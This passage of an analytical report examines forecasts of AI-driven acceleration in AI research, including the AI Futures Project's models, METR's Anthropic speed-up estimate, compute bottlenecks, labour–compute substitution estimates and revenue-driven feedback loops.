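For the last of these forecasts, Lifland and colleagues ran their existing model many times and kept only the runs in which AI made progress about 1.7 times as fast in November 2026. Such runs were rare, so the forecast rests on unusual combinations of assumptions. If METR's figure is too high, or if something other than AI caused more of the speed-up, the method picks the wrong runs. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast dates were later. They published quickly because they thought the matter urgent, and they warned of possible errors. They could not say with confidence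 why their model had given such a large speed-up so low a probability.

The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding three to five years later than the group's previous model did, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

### Where the calculations part

A superhuman AI researcher could arrive in 2027 even if the loop of AI improving AI research cannot yet sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues ask whether progress would speed up if staff and compute were held fixed. Most of the AI Futures Project's methods instead extend trends from a period when both were growing fast. The forecast based on research taste gives a date of 2027 even without any further acceleration.

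There is sharper disagreement about what happens next. Cotra thinks that if the acceleration compounds, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. The forecast for February 2027 also relies on automation speeding up research further. For the acceleration to compound in this way, u would have to be far higher than the averages above, unless growing inputs supplied the rest.

Cotra's own figures allow a rough check. She estimates that sustaining METR's result takes about ten times as much research labour, which with her square-root rule means about 3.2 times as much research effort. Anthropic's index rose about 30 points over that year. If its scale is close to the ECI's,

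u = log 3.2 / 30 ≈ 4% a point

This is well below the 15% threshold, and also below the 7% threshold that applies if efficiency grows tenfold a year. It would reach 7% only if all of the added help had come in about the last six months. In the version of the forecast with a speed-up of 1.2 in May, most of the help came in that period, but not all. METR's result is therefore strong evidence that AI has become useful to researchers, but it does not show that the loop would keep speeding up by itself.

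The rate at which u rises matters more than its average. Cunningham and colleagues expect u to rise but leave its future path open, while Lifland and colleagues extend the recent rise in a straight line. The date they get this way depends on when AI began to help. It is December 2027 if staff reports are accurate, and July 2027 if AI contributed nothing a year earlier, so that all of the rise came afterwards.

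The forecasts also depend on METR's guess that AI caused 80% of the speed-up. If AI caused only half of a 1.9-fold speed-up, it made progress 1.45 times as fast, which would be less at odds with the group's model. Tadepalli's argument about extra research compute points to an even lower figure.

Evidence conflicts on whether AI's help will run into diminishing returns. According to Mowshowitz, one of METR's central conclusions about Anthropic is that no bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns have been observed. But in a METR test based on the NanoGPT speedrun, which Cunningham and colleagues cite, AI agents found improvements cheaply at first, then almost stopped finding them after spending a few thousand dollars per run. Human contributors kept finding improvements, at roughly $2,500 in labour for each 1% gain in speed. The test gave agents a single narrow problem, while Anthropic's researchers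 can choose where to use AI and move on when it stops helping.

The forecast of a 35% to 65% chance of automating all office work before 2028 also assumes that progress in AI research will spread quickly to all of that work. Self-reinforcing progress requires only the skills that improve AI models, and many of these involve tasks whose answers a computer can check. Cunningham and colleagues think an acceleration limited to such skills is more likely in the near term than a general one, because other work may depend on scarce data.

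Money could keep progress accelerating even if the research loop is too weak to do so alone. Better models bring in revenue and investment, which pay for the chips and data used to make still better models. Cunningham and colleagues derive a broader condition that adds these economic loops to the research loop, so a u below 15% could be enough to keep progress accelerating. They calibrated only the research loop, for simplicity and because they expect the economic loops to be slower.

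## Whether progress could keep accelerating with compute held fixed

All the estimates of r come from years when AI companies were adding compute quickly. A software-only loop would have to run on nearly the same chips throughout, because AI researchers could improve methods within weeks, while a new data centre takes a year or more to affect a released model. Past efficiency gains may therefore overstate what research could achieve without more compute.

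### Testing new methods at last year's scale

Part of the problem is that some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) uses made-up numbers to show how this inflates r. Suppose mixture of experts cuts the compute a model needs by a factor of 1.1 when researchers discover it. Training runs then grow a thousandfold, and at the new size it cuts compute by a factor of 4. An analyst who credits the whole factor of 4 to research is also counting the effect of the larger runs. With compute held fixed, the saving would have stayed at a factor of 1.1.

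The distortion is smaller over a single year. In Davidson's main example, a company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. It has a scaling curve for its 2025 methods, which shows how performance rises with compute. According to that curve, the 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. The usual calculation of the efficiency gain is

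10²⁶ / (3 × 10²⁵) ≈ 3.3

For the corrected calculation, the company trains a model with its 2026 methods but only 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount it used in 2025. This model is weaker than the real 2026 model, and the 2025 methods would have needed only 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP to match it. The gain is then

(2.5 × 10²⁵) / 10²⁵ = 2.5

Davidson expects the correction to be small because he guesses that AI companies use the usual method and compare models every few months. Frequent comparisons make the correction smaller because they leave out the growing advantage of old discoveries. For example, the Transformer's lead over the LSTM kept widening for years. Comparisons over many years include that lead, but it cancels out when both the old and the new methods use Transformers. Holding compute fixed removes half of the growth in efficiency, on a logarithmic scale, in Forethought's figures for 2017 to 2025, and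 about a quarter in Davidson's example.

Even a correction that lowers r by about a quarter matters if r is close to 1. If research inputs triple every year, the correction lowers r from 1.1 to 0.83, and the loop fades instead of speeding up. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the same correction lowers r from 2.1 to 1.6, and the loop still sustains itself. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the real numbers. In his example, the extra training run would take a third of the compute of the newest model.

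The correction also leaves out one benefit of growing compute. In earlier work, Davidson lowered his estimate of r because researchers with more hardware can look for methods that work only at scales nobody has tried. There may have been easy discoveries at each new scale, and researchers with fixed hardware would run out of them. Retraining the 2026 methods at the 2025 scale does not remove this effect, because researchers had 2026 hardware when they found those methods.

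### The case for a strong bottleneck

Anson Ho of Epoch AI expects compute to hold back a software-only loop much more than Davidson does. Existing models of the loop attribute efficiency gains to research effort, sometimes combined with compute for experiments. As far as he knows, none includes larger training runs as a source. If most of the measured progress came from scaling up a few methods, as Gundlach and colleagues' experiments suggest, these models greatly overstate the returns to research. Ho's higher estimate of efficiency growth raises r, but on balance he came to think a software-only explosion less likely than before.

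Ho does not rule out that progress could keep accelerating with compute held fixed. Researchers might find methods that greatly improve models at the same training compute, although he suspects that people would already have found any easy ones. Better data could also improve models without larger training runs, for example if AI systems built better RL environments. Ho gives roughly a 15% chance that software would improve by five orders of magnitude in a year once AI automates research.

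Cunningham and colleagues use an extreme case to show what a complete bottleneck would look like:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Here T is training compute, A is the quality of the methods, and min(A, T) is the smaller of the two. If T stays at 10, raising A from 5 to 10 doubles capability from 50 to 100. Raising A further, even to 1,000, adds nothing until the company gets more compute.

They also offer a reply based on what economists call directed technical change. Researchers may have developed methods that work best in large runs because they expected their runs to keep growing. If compute were fixed, they would have more reason to look for methods that improve small runs, as academic laboratories already do to some extent. Past progress would then be a poor guide to how fast that kind of research could go. The NanoGPT speedrun provides a little evidence, since its model never grows. Contestants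 still made training much faster, but mostly with ideas borrowed or adapted from earlier work.

### Whether labour can replace experiments

Researchers also need compute to test their ideas. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) estimates how much compute went into developing 36 pretraining methods used in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Nine needed almost none, mostly because they perform the same mathematics more efficiently, so checking them doesn't require a full training run. About half of the 36 could have been developed with no more than eight H100 chips.

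This suggests that a company with hundreds of thousands of chips could test an enormous number of ideas. But for methods that did need substantial compute, the amount grew about 2.5-fold a year. Barnett also counted only the experiments in the papers that introduced each method, which leaves out failed attempts and many later tests at full scale. Those later tests are important because many ideas that work in small models fail in large ones, as a member of the GPT-4.5 team has said. Small experiments can also miss good ideas. Forethought's podcast episode *Bottlenecks to an Intelligence Explosion in a Data Centre* (2026) discusses how automated researchers with small experiment budgets could struggle with methods like the Transformer, whose benefits appear only at large scale.

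How much fixed compute would slow a software-only loop depends on whether labour and experimental compute are substitutes or complements. If they are substitutes, AI researchers can make up for a shortage of chips by choosing experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones, but if they are complements, extra researchers mostly add to the ideas waiting to be tested.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, describe this with a standard formula from economics:

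research effort = (γ × E^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

E is experimental compute, L is labour and γ is the weight on compute. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. The next table gives an example in which AI multiplies labour by 100, compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| σ | Relationship | Increase in research effort |
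|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Complements | 2-fold |
| 1 | Between the two | 10-fold |
| 2 | Substitutes | 30-fold |

When σ is above 1, the loop sustains itself if r is above 1, as in the simpler model. When σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's weight must exceed 1. This means r must exceed 1.8 with Greenblatt's labour weight of 0.55, and 3 with a weight of one-third. When σ is below 1, adding labour cannot raise research effort past a ceiling. The loop must eventually fade unless ideas become easier to find as methods improve, a possibility Whitfill and Wu consider fairly implausible.

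The ceiling could still be high if σ is slightly below 1, which would allow a long period of faster progress. With equal weights, the ceiling is twice the starting level if σ is 0.5 and about 500 times that level if σ is 0.9.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay over this period. If the two inputs are good substitutes, companies should have responded by using far more compute per employee. The researchers therefore estimated σ as the slope in

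log(research compute / staff) = σ × log(wage / price of compute) + constant

The estimate of σ was 2.58, which means that labour and compute are strong substitutes. But an experiment on a model close to the size of the best ones takes more compute every year, as those models grow. The researchers therefore estimated a second version in which the input is the number of such experiments a company can run, calculated as research compute divided by training compute. That version gave a σ of −0.10. The theory doesn't allow a negative σ, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ near zero would make labour and large experiments almost perfect complements.

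The two versions support opposite forecasts, and the data cannot show which is right. The researchers had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true fraction was constant, getting it wrong would matter little, but if it changed, the assumption could bias both results. The assumption is a bigger problem for the second version because it makes the number of large experiments the same for every company and year. Once the regression adjusts for training compute, only staff numbers can vary with prices, so the near-zero result may largely reflect the assumption.

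The first result is fragile too. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, which is below the threshold. Their staff figures also include people who do no research, and they had to estimate many wages from sources such as job advertisements.

Companies could get better evidence by giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the easier option of asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. METR found that compute was not holding Anthropic back, but Anthropic's compute was growing quickly at the time, so the finding is limited evidence of what would happen with compute held fixed.

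Tadepalli runs a model many times with different assumptions to estimate the chance of a self-sustaining acceleration with fixed compute and human labour. The acceleration occurs in 49% of the runs. However, the estimate leaves out bottlenecks in training and experimental compute, so the chance is lower if either is severe.

### When revenue pays for more compute

In practice, compute would not stay fixed for long, because better models bring in money for more chips. Even an acceleration that came entirely from spending could therefore reinforce itself.

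Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, provide a general theory of such loops. Growth keeps speeding up if the technological and economic loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns to research. Cunningham and colleagues apply this to AI and add up the contributions of three routes. In the notation used earlier for the research loop, their condition becomes

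(r × u × k) + y × (k + d) + (r × k × y × s) > 1

The first term is the research loop. The second covers revenue spent on training compute and data, and the third covers revenue spent on compute for experiments and AI agents. The variable y is the proportional rise in revenue from each additional ECI point, d is the ECI points gained from each unit of log data, and s is the share of research spending that goes to compute. If better models brought in no extra money, y would be zero and only the research loop would remain.

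Cunningham and colleagues did not put numbers into this version, but a rough calculation shows how much revenue could matter. With their values for the research loop (an r of 1, a k of 6.5 and a u of 9%), the first term is about 0.59. They report that AI companies' revenue has roughly tripled each year. If better models caused all of that growth, and the ECI rises 15.5 points a year, then

y = log 3 / 15.5 ≈ 7% a point

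With data left out and s set to two-thirds, the three terms add up to about 1.35, so progress would keep accelerating even though the research loop is too weak to do so alone. If better models caused only half of the growth in revenue, the total would be about 0.97. Marketing and wider adoption also raise revenue, so the lower total may be closer to the truth, and the 9% is probably too high as well.

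A total above 1 means that growth speeds up, but not necessarily quickly. A better training method can spread through a company as soon as researchers have tested it, whereas revenue has to go through chip orders, construction and power connections before it adds compute. In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, AI fully automates software research and does 5% of the work in other sectors, and growth becomes infinite within six years, although real growth would hit physical limits first.

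The slower loops may also be more likely to sustain themselves. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives rough odds of 50% that a loop based on better software alone would do so, 65% for better chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. Factories can make more chips of an existing design without new ideas, so diminishing returns to research are less of an obstacle to chip production.

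Money and physical resources would limit these loops long before growth became infinite. Anthropic's compute bill reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and has grown about fourfold a year. Two more years at that pace would bring it to about $640 billion a year, close to what the largest cloud companies together expected to invest in AI in 2026. One company can buy more chips without greatly changing their price, but prices rise if every company tries to. AI companies also depend heavily on outside investors, so their budgets could shrink if investors lost confidence, even while revenue was growing.

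Power and local politics are further constraints. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Cancellations over the previous three years totalled $85 billion.
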